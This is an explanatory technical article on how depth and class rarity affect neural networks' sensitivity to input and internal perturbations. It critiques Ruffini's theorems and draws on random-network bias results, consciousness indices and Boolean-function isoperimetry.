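# How Depth and Class Rarity Affect the Sensitivity of Trained Neural Networks to Perturbation

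## What perturbation sensitivity means and how it is measured

Perturbation sensitivity is how much a neural network's output changes when its input, or a value inside it, changes by a given amount. A slight change to a photograph, or to one of the numbers an image classifier computes from it, may leave the classifier's answer unchanged or change it from "panda" to another label. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) found that for every network they studied and every image they tried, a barely visible change to the image could make the network misclassify it.

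Most disturbances to a trained network die out before they reach the output, but some spread to it. Researchers often attribute the difference to the number of layers in the network or to how rare the input's class is. However, "rare" has two meanings in this context, and "sensitive" has at least four.

### A layered classifier

A neural network is a function that combines many simple units. *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (Petersen and Zech, 2025) defines a unit as a function that multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds up the products and a constant (the bias), and passes the sum through a fixed activation function. A popular activation function is the ReLU, which outputs the sum if it is positive and zero otherwise. The units are arranged in layers, and each layer takes its inputs from the layer before. The layers between the input and the output are called hidden layers.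 Petersen and Zech define depth as the number of hidden layers, and a shallow network has just one.

A classifier has one output, called a logit, for each class. A logit can be any real number, and the classifier predicts the class with the largest one. The softmax function turns logits into probabilities by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the sum of all the results.

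A network's weights and biases start at random values. During training, a loss function measures how far the outputs are from the correct labels on a set of examples, and gradient descent adjusts the weights and biases step by step to lower the average loss. Once training stops, the network is a fixed function, and everything below is a property of that function. A "random network" has the same layout, but its weights still have random values.

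### A small example in numbers

Take a network with two inputs, x₁ and x₂, two hidden ReLU units and two classes, A and B:

- h₁ = ReLU(2x₁) and h₂ = ReLU(x₂)
- logit of A = h₁ + h₂
- logit of B = h₁ − h₂ + 2

The network has two layers of weights and a depth of 1 by the count above. At the input (1, 2), both hidden units equal 2, the logits are 4 and 2, and softmax gives class A a probability of 0.88.

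The Jacobian is the matrix of derivatives of the outputs with respect to the inputs. At (1, 2) its rows are (2, 1) for A and (2, −1) for B. Raising x₁ by 0.1 raises both logits by 0.2, which moves the logit vector a distance of 0.28. Raising x₂ by 0.1 raises A by 0.1 and lowers B by 0.1, which moves it 0.14. No input change of the same size moves the logits further than a change in x₁ alone. The ratio of output movement to input movement in that direction, √8 or about 2.83, is the Jacobian's largest singular value.

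The usual summary for the average direction is the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of all squared entries, which here is √10, or 3.16. Novak, Bahri and colleagues (2018) explain why in *Sensitivity and Generalization in Neural Networks*. If every input coordinate receives small independent Gaussian noise of variance ε, the expected squared change in the output is about ε times the squared Frobenius norm. This average (3.16) exceeds the maximum (2.83) because the noise disturbs every coordinate at once, so its total length grows with the number of coordinates. For a random disturbance of fixed length, dividing the Frobenius norm by the square root of that number gives 2.24, which is below the maximum.

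A large change in the logits does not always change the predicted class. In the example, moving along x₁ changes the logits most but has no effect on the prediction, because both logits change by the same amount. Where x₂ is positive, A's logit exceeds B's by 2x₂ − 2, so the decision boundary is the line x₂ = 1. The boundary distance of an input is the size of the smallest disturbance that changes its predicted class, which *Robustness of classifiers* (2016) equates with the shortest distance to the boundary. For the input (1, 2), it is 1. *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (2015) averages this distance over all inputs, weighted by how often they occur, to get one figure for the whole classifier.

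The flip rate is the share of disturbances, of a given kind and size, that change the predicted class. It means little unless the kind and size are stated, because it depends on both. For example, a disturbance of length 2 in a random direction flips the prediction for the input (1, 2) one time in three. Disturbances shorter than 1 never flip it, and for very long ones the rate approaches one half.

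### Steepness and closeness to the boundary

Suppose someone multiplies both logits of the example network by ten. The Jacobian grows tenfold and the boundary stays exactly where it was. That makes it easy to build a steep function far from its boundary and a flat one right beside it:

| Logits | Input | Frobenius norm, logits | Frobenius norm, probabilities | Boundary distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
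| multiplied by 10 | (1, 6) | 31.6 | about 10⁻⁴² | 5 |
| as given | (1, 2) | 3.16 | 0.30 | 1 |
| divided by 10 | (1, 1.1) | 0.316 | 0.07 | 0.1 |

The logits of the network in the top row are a hundred times steeper than those of the network in the bottom row, yet its input lies fifty times further from the boundary. The distance to the boundary depends on both the winning class's lead and how fast a perturbation can reduce that lead. Petersen and Zech make this explicit for ReLU networks, which are piecewise linear. Within one linear region, the distance to the boundary is the lead divided by the norm of the lead's gradient.

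The column for probabilities differs from the column for logits because softmax saturates. When one class leads by a wide margin, its probability is already almost 1, and even large changes in the logits hardly affect it. Novak and colleagues measured the Jacobian of the probabilities because the logit version predicted test performance less well in their experiments. With this measure, some misclassified test images had Jacobian norms many orders of magnitude smaller than those of correctly classified images, because the softmax output is also flat when a network is confidently wrong.

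Shu and Zhu (2019), in *Sensitivity Analysis of Deep Neural Networks*, point out that the Jacobian norm changes with the scale of the inputs. Storing pixel values from 0 to 255 instead of 0 to 1, and adjusting the first layer's weights to compensate, makes the same classifier's Jacobian 255 times smaller. Comparing two networks by this norm makes sense only if both take inputs on the same scale.

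### Random and worst-case disturbances

A random disturbance has a direction drawn by chance, whereas finding a worst-case disturbance takes a search for the direction that does the most damage for its size. In high dimensions, a worst-case disturbance does far more damage than a random one of the same size. Szegedy and colleagues trained a network with two hidden layers of 100 units to recognise handwritten digits, using half of the training images in MNIST, a standard dataset. The network misread 2% of undisturbed test images. The researchers then searched for a small disturbance to each test image that would change its predicted class. These disturbances averaged 0.062 per pixel, on a scale where pixels run from 0 to 1, and raised the error rate to 100% by construction. Gaussian noise of almost the same size, 0.06, produced 2.2% errors.

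Geometry explains much of the difference between random and worst-case disturbances. Only the component of a disturbance that points toward the boundary moves the input closer to it, and in d dimensions a random disturbance of length 1 has a component of only about 1/√d in any fixed direction. Random noise therefore has to be about √d times longer than the worst-case disturbance to reach the boundary. Franceschi (2018), in *Robustness of classifiers to uniform $\ell_p$ and Gaussian noise*, derives this scaling, up to constants, for linear classifiers with randomly chosen weights, and extends the analysis to boundaries that are roughly flat near the input. An MNIST image has 784 pixels, so the factor is 28. Szegedy and colleagues also tried noise of size 1 per pixel, about 16 times the size of their worst-case disturbances, which left the digits hardly readable and reduced accuracy to 51%.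 That ratio is of the same order of magnitude as the predicted 28, which is probably as close as a rule for flat boundaries can be expected to get.

A network can be very sensitive to perturbation in the worst case and very insensitive on average, so measuring one provides little evidence about the other. The largest singular value and the boundary distance measure worst-case sensitivity, while the Frobenius norm and the flip rate under random noise measure average sensitivity.

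Measured boundary distances are also upper bounds on the true distances. Computing the exact distance for a real network is hard, so researchers search for small perturbations that change the predicted class and report the size of the smallest one they find.

### Small disturbances, large ones, and flips that are correct

The Jacobian describes the effect of very small disturbances. In a ReLU network, it stays exact until a unit switches on or off, which changes the slopes. At the input (1, −0.5) in the example, the unit h₂ is off. Any disturbance shorter than 0.5 leaves the class probabilities unchanged, so their Jacobian is zero, but a disturbance slightly longer than 1.5 can change the class from B to A. Novak and colleagues therefore also counted how many times units switch as the input moves along a path.

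Large disturbances also make it unclear whether a flip is a mistake. Enough noise makes a picture of a hand unrecognizable, and a classifier is then right to stop answering "hand". Petersen and Zech account for this in their definition of an adversarial example, which requires that an ideal classifier (in effect, a person) would still assign the disturbed input to its old class. The trained network must also classify the input correctly before the disturbance and incorrectly after it. Flip rate and boundary distance do not distinguish correct flips from errors.

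### Disturbances inside the network

An internal perturbation changes something other than the input. There are several kinds, and the example at (1, 2) shows how much their effects can differ.

The smallest intervention is on a single unit. Setting h₁ to zero lowers both logits by 2, so A still leads by 2. Setting h₂ to zero makes the logits 2 for A and 4 for B, so the prediction becomes B. Although the two units are in the same layer and have the same value, only zeroing h₂ changes the prediction.

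One can also shift a layer's whole activation vector, the list of all its units' values for one input, which here is (2, 2). Everything said above about random and worst-case directions applies at every layer, with the Jacobian taken from that layer to the output.

Changing a weight differs from changing an input because the weight affects the network's response to every input. Lowering the weight from x₂ to h₂ from 1 to 0.4 moves the boundary from x₂ = 1 to x₂ = 2.5, which flips the input (1, 2) to B but leaves (1, 6) in A. Shu and Zhu consider disturbances of the weights, in the whole network or in one layer, as well as disturbances of the input. The problem of scale is worse for weights, because their typical sizes differ between kinds of layer and there is no agreed way to say that two changes to them are equally large. Shu and Zhu's measure avoids this problem by judging a disturbance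 by how much it shifts the predicted probabilities.

### Two meanings of "rare class"

Class frequency is the share of training examples that belong to a class. Class volume is the share of all possible inputs that a network or rule assigns to that class, and neither quantity determines the other.

An example from Ruffini (2016), in *Models, networks and algorithmic complexity*, shows how much class frequency and class volume can differ. Consider images of a million pixels with 24 bits each, sorted into "hand" and "not hand". There are 2 to the power 24,000,000 possible images. Moving and rotating a template hand, with six parameters of 64 bits each, gives about 10¹¹⁶ hand images. Adding backgrounds multiplies that number vastly, but hand images remain a tiny share of the total. Even if the hand fixed only a tenth of the pixels and the others could take any value, that share would have more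 than 700,000 zeros after the decimal point. Now suppose an engineer trains the classifier on 9,000 photographs of hands and 1,000 of other things. "Hand" would have a class frequency of 90% and a class volume of practically zero, while "not hand" would be the rare class in the data but fill nearly the whole input space.

The volume of a class also depends on whether a person or the network assigns images to it. Petersen and Zech discuss a classifier for pandas and wombats. A person would put almost every possible image in neither class, because almost every possible image is noise. The network has only two outputs, so it must label each noise image panda or wombat. The two classes therefore fill the input space under the network's labels, even though both have negligible volume under a person's. Arguments that rely on a class having small volume apply most directly to a network with a class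 for everything else, such as "not hand".

### Four positions and the questions that divide them

Ruffini argues that a disturbance to an input from a class of tiny volume spreads to the output if the network is trained and about as compact as its task allows. Ruffini adds that a disturbance to a unit spreads this way only if the network is also deep. A simpler position is that geometry alone makes a class of tiny volume fragile in any network that recognises it correctly, because nearly every change to one of its members moves it out of the class. Others attribute sensitivity to the layers. Each layer can stretch its input, so the total possible stretching is a product that may grow exponentially with depth, as in a bound that Petersen and Zech give and describe as possibly pessimistic. A fourth position, based on measurements such as those of Novak and colleagues, is that training itself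 makes networks stable around familiar inputs.

These positions differ on three questions. The first is whether depth raises sensitivity after training, as the multiplication of stretches suggests, or whether training cancels the effect. The second is whether inputs from rare classes are more sensitive, in which sense of "rare", and whether the kind of network matters. The third concerns disturbances that begin inside the network. Ruffini's argument implies that nearly every unit in a compact deep network matters to the result, whereas a network with spare capacity could lose many units and still give the same answer.

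## The argument that compact deep networks pass on disturbances of rare-class inputs

Ruffini came to this subject from neuroscience. He had proposed a theory of consciousness that relies on "models", meaning programs that reproduce a set of data. In his 2016 technical note, he asked under what conditions a neural network would contain such a model. The note has two theorems about disturbances, one for inputs and one for units inside the network. Ruffini argues for both in ordinary prose and reports no experiments.

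### Short programs and efficient networks

The argument starts from the algorithmic complexity of a string, also called Kolmogorov complexity, which is the length of the shortest program that prints it. A billion digits of π have low complexity because a short program can compute them, while a billion random digits have high complexity because no program does much better than listing them. Everyday compression methods don't detect this difference. Lempel-Ziv, the method on which zip files are based, shortens data by finding repeated stretches, and the digits of π have no useful ones.

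Ruffini extends the idea from strings to classifiers. His class function f assigns 1 to every image of a hand and 0 to every other image. Its complexity, K[f], is the length of the shortest program that lists all the images in class 1, given their order. The program could contain a hand template, a rule for moving and rotating it, and a loop over positions and backgrounds.

Ruffini argues that how hard hands are to recognise can be measured by how hard they are to generate, because a few extra lines of code turn a program for one task into a program for the other. A generator can be used to recognise a hand by running it through all its settings and checking whether any result matches the image. A classifier can be used to generate hands by running it on every possible image and keeping those it identifies as hands. Both procedures would take impractically long, but algorithmic complexity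 does not depend on running time.

In the hand example, the template's six parameters can specify any one hand image on a plain background in 384 bits, whereas an arbitrary image takes 24 million bits.

Ruffini calls a function "deep" when it is simple to describe but rich in output, so that K[f] is tiny compared with the Lempel-Ziv compressed size of the class's images. One of his examples reads successive images off the digits of π. A "shallow" function has no description shorter than a look-up table. Both words describe the function, regardless of how many layers the network that computes it has.

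Ruffini then conjectures that deep functions suit deep networks. Each layer acts as one step of a program, and later steps can reuse the results of earlier ones. For example, a function of eight inputs might combine them in pairs, then combine the four results in pairs, then combine the last two. A network with a layer for each round can copy this structure with a few small parts. A network with one hidden layer has to do everything in a single step, which in his view leaves it little better than a look-up table. He ranks recurrent networks, which can repeat their steps indefinitely, above both, but only sketches a proof of this ranking.

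The efficiency of a network N that computes f is the ratio K[f]/l(N), where l(N) is the length of the shortest program that specifies the network's layout and weights. After some normalisation, the ratio lies between 0 and 1. It is close to 1 when nearly all of the network's description is needed to specify f, and close to 0 when most of the description is unnecessary, for example because it describes units with no path to the output.

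### Disturbing the input

Theorem 2 concerns a class that makes up a tiny fraction of the input space but is still far larger than the program that describes it. Ruffini takes an efficient network D that classifies every image correctly, and a second network with the same layout but random weights. He gives both networks an image of a hand, then disturbs the image.

The trained network outputs 1 for the original hand image. Hand images are so rare among all images that the disturbed image almost certainly doesn't show a hand, so the output changes to 0. If the original doesn't show a hand, the disturbed image almost certainly doesn't either, and the output stays at 0. The random network's outputs are random before and after the disturbance, so the average change is zero. Ruffini writes each result as the average of the output before minus the output after, and concludes that disturbances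 spread only in the trained network and only for the rare class.

The minus sign causes trouble. A change from 1 to 0 counts as +1 and a change from 0 to 1 counts as −1, so a network that flips constantly in both directions scores zero. The flip rate does not have this problem. If "random" means that the second network in effect tosses a fair coin for each image, the two measures compare as follows:

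| Network | Original image | Ruffini's average | Flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained | hand | 1 | 1 |
| Trained | not a hand | 0 | 0 |
| Random | hand | 0 | ½ |
| Random | not a hand | 0 | ½ |

The coin-tossing network passes on half of all disturbances for both classes, as measured by flip rate, so disturbances do not die out in it.

A deeper problem is that Ruffini never says how large the disturbance is. Suppose it can turn the hand into any image with equal probability. The chance of leaving the class is then 1 minus the class volume, which is practically 1. This is true, but it only repeats the premise that the class is small. The argument uses only one fact about the network, that it classifies correctly. An inefficient or shallow network that computed the same function would classify every disturbed image the same way, so efficiency and depth contribute nothing to Theorem 2.

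The effect of a small disturbance depends on which images lie close to the original, and class volume alone does not determine which ones do. Ruffini's method for building a classifier from a generator has two versions. One requires an exact match, so changing a single pixel on the hand could be enough to move the image out of the class, though changing the background often just produces another hand image. The other accepts any image within some error ε of a generated hand, so a clean hand image can stay in the class after small disturbances.

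Some tiny classes contain very stable members. Suppose a black-and-white image of 784 pixels counts as "bright" if at least 90% of its pixels are white. Fewer than one in 10¹²⁰ of all possible images are bright, and a single unit with equal weights recognises them. This class meets all of Ruffini's premises because it has a short description, occupies a minute share of the input space and still has an enormous number of members. Yet an all-white image stays bright after any 78 of its pixels turn black.

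The all-white image is unusual, because most bright images are right at the 90% limit, where changing one pixel is usually enough to take them out of the class. Mathematical results on small-set expansion extend this observation to many kinds of small classes, and they also hold regardless of the network.

### What random networks do instead

De Palma, Kiani and Lloyd (2018), in *Random deep neural networks are biased towards simple functions*, studied wide ReLU networks with random Gaussian weights that classify strings of n bits, coded as −1 and +1, by the sign of a single output. They proved that such a network usually assigns the same class to a string and to strings that differ from it in many places.

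In their informal argument, flipping one bit changes the output by a random amount, about 2/√n times the output's typical size. If the effects of successive flips are independent, they accumulate like a random walk, so h flips move the output by about 2√(h/n) times its typical size. This movement is large enough to reverse the output's sign after about n/4 flips. The formal theorem guarantees that the number of flips needed grows in proportion to n, and in simulations of networks with two hidden layers it was about n/3.

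A search for the most damaging bits gets there much sooner, with roughly √(n/(2π ln n)) flips. Simulations matched this formula's constant to within 1.5%. De Palma and colleagues compare both figures with those for a classifier drawn uniformly from all possible classifiers, which does behave like a separate coin toss for every string:

| | Coin-toss classifier | Random ReLU network | Same, n = 784 | Same, n = 24 million |
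|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random flips needed to change the class | 2 | about n/3 | about 260 | about 8 million |
| Flips to the nearest string of the other class | 1 | about √(n/(2π ln n)) | 4.3 | 474 |

The last column applies the formulas to an input as large as Ruffini's images, treating each bit as a separate input. A typical random network of this kind would keep its answer until a large part of the image was randomised. The same theory predicts that, in a network without biases, flipping one random bit changes the answer with probability about 2/(π√n), where n is the number of input bits. This is about 2% for 784 bits and one in 7,700 for 24 million, whereas Ruffini's assumption, taken literally, implies 50%.

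Ruffini is therefore right that small random disturbances die out in random networks, but his explanation is wrong. They die out because the outputs before and after the disturbance are almost perfectly correlated. What he calls a "random outcome" is random only in that nobody can predict the answer before the weights are drawn, and once the weights are fixed, similar images get the same answer.

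Even large disturbances often leave the class unchanged. Suppose an unrelated random string replaces the whole input. The formula that De Palma and colleagues give for the correlation between two outputs implies that the class then changes about one time in three with two hidden layers, and about one time in six with ten. This is because a random ReLU network tends to put most inputs into one class, and this tendency grows with the number of layers.

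Mingard, Skalse and colleagues (2019), in *Neural networks are a priori biased towards Boolean functions with low entropy*, first analysed this lopsidedness in a perceptron, a single unit with a threshold, with inputs coded as 0 and 1, random weights and no bias. They proved that the number of inputs it assigns to class 1 is equally likely to take any value from 0 to one less than the total number of inputs. The smaller class therefore holds less than a tenth of the input space in one case in five. They also proved that, for very wide networks, each added ReLU layer strengthens the tendency towards lopsided classes.

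A random network can thus have a small class, which weakens Ruffini's contrast but does not remove it. The probability that a random perceptron's class 1 has a volume share below some small q is only about q, so nobody will ever draw one with a class as rare as "hand".

De Palma and colleagues show that any classifier that tolerates many flips has low algorithmic complexity, but a classifier with low algorithmic complexity can still be sensitive to flips. For example, one line of code can compute parity, which is whether the number of white pixels is odd, yet every flip changes the answer. Random networks almost never compute parity, and their bias favours functions that are both algorithmically simple and insensitive to flips. *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (2023) reviews related experiments, which found that randomly drawn ReLU networks are exponentially more likely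 to compute functions whose output tables Lempel-Ziv compression can shorten.

Parity also counts against Ruffini's diagnosis. Its two classes each fill half the input space, so neither is rare, yet a compact network that computes parity passes on every one-bit disturbance.

The claim that random networks are insensitive is safest when limited to ReLU networks. With tanh, an S-shaped activation function, and certain weight scales, the number of flips needed can shrink exponentially as layers are added, so a deep random network could be quite sensitive at realistic input sizes.

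De Palma and colleagues also trained networks of the same layout to tell even handwritten digits from odd ones in MNIST, using images of 784 black-and-white pixels. The networks reached 98.8% accuracy on test images. For random strings, the nearest string of the other class was roughly 4.3 flips away, about the same as in untrained networks. The average distance was 10.5 flips for correctly classified test images and 2.3 for misclassified ones. These figures are upper bounds because they come from a step-by-step search. Training had made the networks less sensitive around real images, the opposite of what one would expect from Ruffini's comparison. This result does not refute Theorem 2, because "even" and "odd", like "panda" and "wombat", are not rare classes under the network's own labels.

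### Disturbing a unit

Theorem 3 is the more original claim because it depends on the network's internals. Ruffini considers the effect of changing one unit's value or activation function while the network processes a rare-class input.

He expects an efficient shallow network that computes a deep function to have about as many units as there are possible images. Each unit then handles a few entries of the look-up table, and disturbing it affects only those. An efficient deep network has far fewer units and reuses each one throughout the calculation, so disturbing any unit should affect the whole function. If it did not, he argues, removing the unit would give a simpler network that performed equally well, contradicting the assumption that the network was efficient. He adds that the altered output always falls into the larger class.

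The removal step works only for a unit that affects no predictions, such as h₁ in the example network with hidden units h₁ and h₂. A unit has to stay if it matters for even one input, but Theorem 3 requires it to matter for nearly every input in the rare class. For example, a hand detector could have one unit for left hands and another for right hands, and output 1 if either is active. Removing either unit would ruin the detector, but zeroing the left-hand unit has no effect on a picture of a right hand, because that unit is already at zero. Another network might mirror the image and use one unit for both hands, but nothing guarantees that every class allows such a shortcut.

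The removal argument doesn't depend on depth either, because the smallest possible shallow network has no removable units, just like the smallest possible deep one. Ruffini distinguishes the two by claiming that a shallow network must be a look-up table, but that is false for some functions. The "bright" classifier above consists of a single unit, and a large enough disturbance to that unit changes the answer for every bright image.

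Another problem is that efficiency depends on the length of a network's description, and a regular network can have many units but a short description. Suppose we make 101 identical copies of an efficient network and take the majority output. Describing this step adds only a few dozen bits, so if the original function needs thousands of bits, the efficiency hardly falls. Disturbing any unit in one copy leaves the output unchanged, because the other 100 copies still agree. Only the few units that count the votes are still critical. The enlarged network is efficient and correct, and it can be arbitrarily deep, but almost none of its units matters individually. Deleting one of them would even make the description longer, because it would have to include the exception.

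This seems to be the most serious gap. Avoiding it would require defining efficiency by the number of units or connections. That would change the theory, since its purpose was the link to algorithmic complexity.

Finally, class volume does not determine whether a disturbance moves inputs into the larger or the smaller class. Class volume counts images, but disturbing a unit produces an internal state that may not correspond to any image. The example network without h₁ outputs A whenever h₂ exceeds 1. Setting h₂ to zero therefore makes the output B for every input, and adding 5 to h₂ makes it A for every input, whichever class is larger. Similarly, raising the final unit of a hand detector far enough makes it report a hand in every picture. Ruffini claims that disturbances always lead into the larger class and that inputs from the larger class are safe, but he does not give the argument about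 internal states that this claim would need.

### The link to a measure of consciousness

Ruffini suggests that Theorem 3 "potentially establishes a link" between algorithmic complexity and the perturbational complexity index (PCI). Adenauer Casali and colleagues introduced the index in 2013 to estimate whether a person is conscious. A magnetic coil held to the head sends a pulse into the cortex, electrodes on the scalp record how the activity spreads, and a Lempel-Ziv algorithm measures how compressible the recording is. Virmani and Nagaraj (2016), in *A Compression-Complexity Measure of Integrated Information*, report that researchers have tested the index during wakefulness, dreaming and dreamless sleep, under three anaesthetics, and in patients who had emerged from coma. The index is high when people are awake and low in dreamless sleep.

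In Ruffini's account, a conscious brain runs short programs with rich outputs. A pulse spreads widely because the network is compact, and the resulting activity looks unrelated from place to place because the units respond nonlinearly. Lempel-Ziv compression therefore shortens the data very little, as it does with the digits of π.

Theorem 3 is about whether one output bit changes, however, while PCI measures how varied the response is across many places and moments. A disturbance could push every unit the same way, which would flip the output but produce a recording that compresses very well, and so a low PCI. PCI also changes within the same brain over a night, while the wiring stays largely the same. In the whole-brain simulations of *Spatiotemporal brain complexity quantifies consciousness outside of perturbation paradigms*, complex responses to stimulation appeared only when the model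 operated in a particular regime. The complexity of the response therefore depends on the network's state as well as its structure, and Ruffini's efficiency ratio describes only the structure.

Researchers have since applied the idea to artificial networks, though usually without drawing on Ruffini's theorems. Virmani and Nagaraj built a perturb-and-compress measure for networks of three to five logic gates. They feed one gate a random sequence and then a constant one, and compare how compressible the other gates' outputs are. Their method ranked the networks in an order similar to the one given by Φ, a theoretical measure of how much information a system generates as a whole beyond what its parts generate. The networks were untrained, so the results cannot show what training or efficiency contributes.

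Phua (2025), in *Can We Test Consciousness Theories on AI?*, came closer to a test with trained networks. He trained small agents to move around a grid and report cues they had seen earlier. One type had a "workspace" of four memory slots through which all information about the cues had to pass. Phua injected a pulse of noise, recorded the internal states that followed and compressed the record. The resulting score averaged 0.33 for the workspace agent, 0.84 for a plain feedforward agent and 0.78 for a recurrent one, over 20 training runs of each.

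Yet the workspace agent was extremely fragile. Noise at 4% of the size of the normal signal lowered its accuracy from 100% to 75%. The disturbance propagated strongly to the output but produced only a simple response. Phua suggests that the shared workspace drives many parts of the network in the same way, which makes their activity redundant.

The comparison is hard to interpret because the high PCI scores of the two agents without a workspace may reflect disorder. In a related experiment, these agents did little better than guessing, because the cues reached a network only through the workspace. Phua treats the result as specific to this design, not as a refutation of PCI in humans. The result does rule out the assumption that PCI keeps its meaning in every network.

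Work on language models has moved further from the original procedure. In *Dynamical Systems Analysis Reveals Functional Regimes in Large Language Models*, Ugail and Howard (2026) computed a brain-inspired index from the activity of GPT-2-medium, an older model with 24 layers, as it wrote text. They permanently damaged layers 20 to 23 instead of sending in a pulse. They either removed three quarters of the attention heads (the parts that draw on earlier words) or added noise to the weights. On reasoning prompts, the index was lower in the damaged models than in the intact model.

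However, Ugail and Howard recorded from layers 1, 4, 7 and 10, and damage to later layers can affect earlier ones only through the words the model has already written. The drop may therefore reflect a change in the text more than a disturbance spreading through the network. In a University of Bradford statement reposted by WNY Chamber, Howard described damaged networks whose complexity rose under some conditions while their performance fell. Because the score has both fallen and risen in damaged networks, it is a poor guide to whether a network is working well.

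Even so, Niazi's *Beyond mimicry* proposes perturbational complexity as one of four components of a test battery for artificial systems. Van Rooyen (2026) objects more generally, in *A Cross-Entropy Audit (CEA) for Consciousness Tests*, that when researchers move a test from brains to machines, they no longer know how often it is wrong. He demonstrated this with a different test, which checks whether responses fall into two distinct states. The unadapted version wrongly found two states in 989 of 12,000 simulated datasets in which the responses varied smoothly. Nobody appears to have checked PCI on artificial networks in a similar way. None of the studies by Phua, by Virmani and Nagaraj, or by Ugail and Howard compared inputs from rare and common classes, as Ruffini's link would require.

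### If the network really is efficient

Ruffini concedes that a network can classify perfectly and still be wasteful. For example, a program could write and erase a billion random digits before printing the right label. He hopes that the way networks develop will prevent this. An evolutionary search that starts with small programs and gradually enlarges them would find a compact solution before a bloated one, and brains have to limit their use of energy and memory.

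In standard training, by contrast, an engineer fixes the number of units in advance, and gradient descent adjusts the weights without any direct pressure to shorten their description. The networks that De Palma and colleagues trained on MNIST had about 1.2 million weights each, and listing them at 32 bits per weight takes 39 million bits. If the starting weights were truly random, many of their digits probably survive training, and no program can specify those digits without listing them. Untrained networks are even more wasteful by Ruffini's ratio, because their incompressible weights compute a very simple function.

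Nobody can measure the ratio exactly, because no general procedure computes algorithmic complexity. Ruffini avoids this problem by allowing only programs whose loops run a fixed number of times. These programs always stop, so an exhaustive search can in principle find the shortest one, but for a function on images that search is infeasible in practice.

Assuming that a network is efficient adds nothing to the argument about input disturbances, because any two networks that compute the same function respond to them identically. Any remaining fragility comes from the shape and size of the class. For disturbances inside the network, the assumption helps only if it is stricter, meaning that removing any unit would change the function. Every unit then affects the output for at least one input, but we still don't know how many rare-class inputs each unit affects, or how large a disturbance must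 be to matter.

The argument still supports a weaker prediction that can be tested. If a compact network has to reuse its units for many inputs, then removing spare units from a trained network while preserving its function should raise the flip rate when one of the remaining units is disturbed. Experiments would need to measure whether the rise is larger in deep networks than in shallow ones, and larger for rare classes than for common ones.

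## The argument that small classes are fragile whatever the network

Ruffini's Theorem 2 uses only one property of the network, that it classifies correctly. The remaining question is how easily a disturbance moves a point out of a set that fills a small share of the input space. Mathematicians who study Boolean functions, which assign one of two values to each string of bits, have precise answers. Unlike Theorem 2, their results account for the size of the disturbance.

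### Counting the bits that change the class

Two strings of n bits are neighbours if they differ in exactly one bit. The strings of n bits are the corners of an n-dimensional cube, the Boolean cube, whose edges join neighbours. A class is a set of corners, and its class volume p is the fraction of all corners it contains. A boundary edge has one end in the class and the other outside it. *Analysis of Boolean Functions* (O'Donnell and Tan, 2012) calls a bit pivotal for a string if flipping it changes the string's class.

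A string with five pivotal bits lies on five boundary edges. Each boundary edge has one end inside the class and one outside, so counting from either side gives the same total. The members make up a share p of all strings and the non-members a share 1 − p, so

p × (average pivotal bits of a member) = (1 − p) × (average pivotal bits of a non-member).

Members therefore have on average (1 − p)/p times as many pivotal bits as non-members, or 99 times as many for a class with a volume of 1%. The same ratio holds for flip rates under any noise that is as likely to turn string x into string y as y into x. A disturbance thus changes the answer far more often when it starts in the rare class, and this part of Theorem 2 still holds. It is true of a trained network, a random network that happens to have a class of that size, and a hand-written rule.

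Members of a class of volume p have at least log₂(1/p) pivotal bits on average, a minimum that the ratio does not give. This is the edge-isoperimetric inequality, which Keevash and Long (2017), in *A stability result for the cube edge isoperimetric inequality*, credit to Bernstein, Harper, Hart and Lindsey.

In a class with p × 2ⁿ members, a member has on average at least log₂(1/p) pivotal bits. The proof uses information theory. If a member is chosen at random, the uncertainty about which one it is amounts to n − log₂(1/p) bits. Suppose all of its bits except one are revealed. If the hidden bit is pivotal, only one of its values keeps the string in the class, so no uncertainty remains. If it isn't pivotal, both values are possible, and one bit of uncertainty remains. The sum of these remaining uncertainties over all positions can't exceed the total uncertainty. On average, therefore, at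 most n − log₂(1/p) of a member's n bits aren't pivotal, and the rest are.

An AND of k inputs reaches the minimum. Its class consists of the strings in which k chosen bits all equal 1, so its volume is 2⁻ᵏ, and each member has exactly k pivotal bits. Eldan and Gross (2019), in *Concentration on the Boolean hypercube via pathwise stochastic analysis*, note that only classes of this type, in which some bits are fixed and the others are free, reach the minimum.

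This minimum is surprisingly low. An AND of 20 pixels in a black-and-white image of 784 pixels defines a class that fills about a millionth of the space, yet flipping one random pixel of a member changes its class only 2.6% of the time. In a majority vote among 785 bits, each class fills half the space. An average string has about 22 pivotal bits, meaning bits whose flip changes the result, by O'Donnell and Tan's formula, √(2n/π). A random flip therefore changes the class about 2.8% of the time, slightly more often than for the much smaller AND class.

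However, the pivotal bits are distributed differently in the two classes. Every member of the AND class has 20, while in the majority vote only the 5.7% of strings with a margin of one vote have any, and each of those has 393. Eldan and Gross prove that if the average is within a constant factor of the minimum, a constant proportion of the members have at least one pivotal bit. A small class close to the minimum therefore can't have nearly all its members away from the boundary, as the majority vote does. Keevash and Long show that a class whose average exceeds the minimum by no more than a fixed number of bits is nearly a union of separate ANDs, and that the number of ANDs needed does not grow with n.

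In many small classes, members average far more pivotal bits than the minimum. If no two members of a class are neighbours, all n bits of every member are pivotal. The class of "bright" images from the previous section, in which at least 90% of the 784 pixels are white, has a volume of about 2⁻⁴²², so the minimum average is about 422 pivotal pixels. Its members average 628, although the all-white image has none.

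### Redrawing many bits at once

A realistic disturbance changes more than one bit. O'Donnell and Tan describe noise by the correlation ρ between the old string and the new one. One way to produce this noise is to keep each bit with probability ρ and otherwise redraw it by flipping a fair coin. With ρ = 0.9, this redraws 10% of the bits but changes only about 5%, because half the redrawn bits keep their old values.

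The small-set expansion theorem limits how often a class can keep its members under this noise. If x is a random member of a class of volume p, the noisy version of x is still in the class with probability at most

p^((1 − ρ)/(1 + ρ)).

When the noise redraws every bit, ρ is 0 and the limit is p itself. That is the case in which a disturbance can turn a hand into any image with equal probability. Smaller disturbances give much weaker limits:

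| Class volume | 1% of bits redrawn | 10% of bits redrawn | 50% of bits redrawn |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.98 | 0.78 | 0.22 |
| 2⁻²⁰ (about one in a million) | 0.93 | 0.48 | 0.01 |
| 2⁻²⁰⁰ | 0.50 | 0.0007 | about 10⁻²⁰ |

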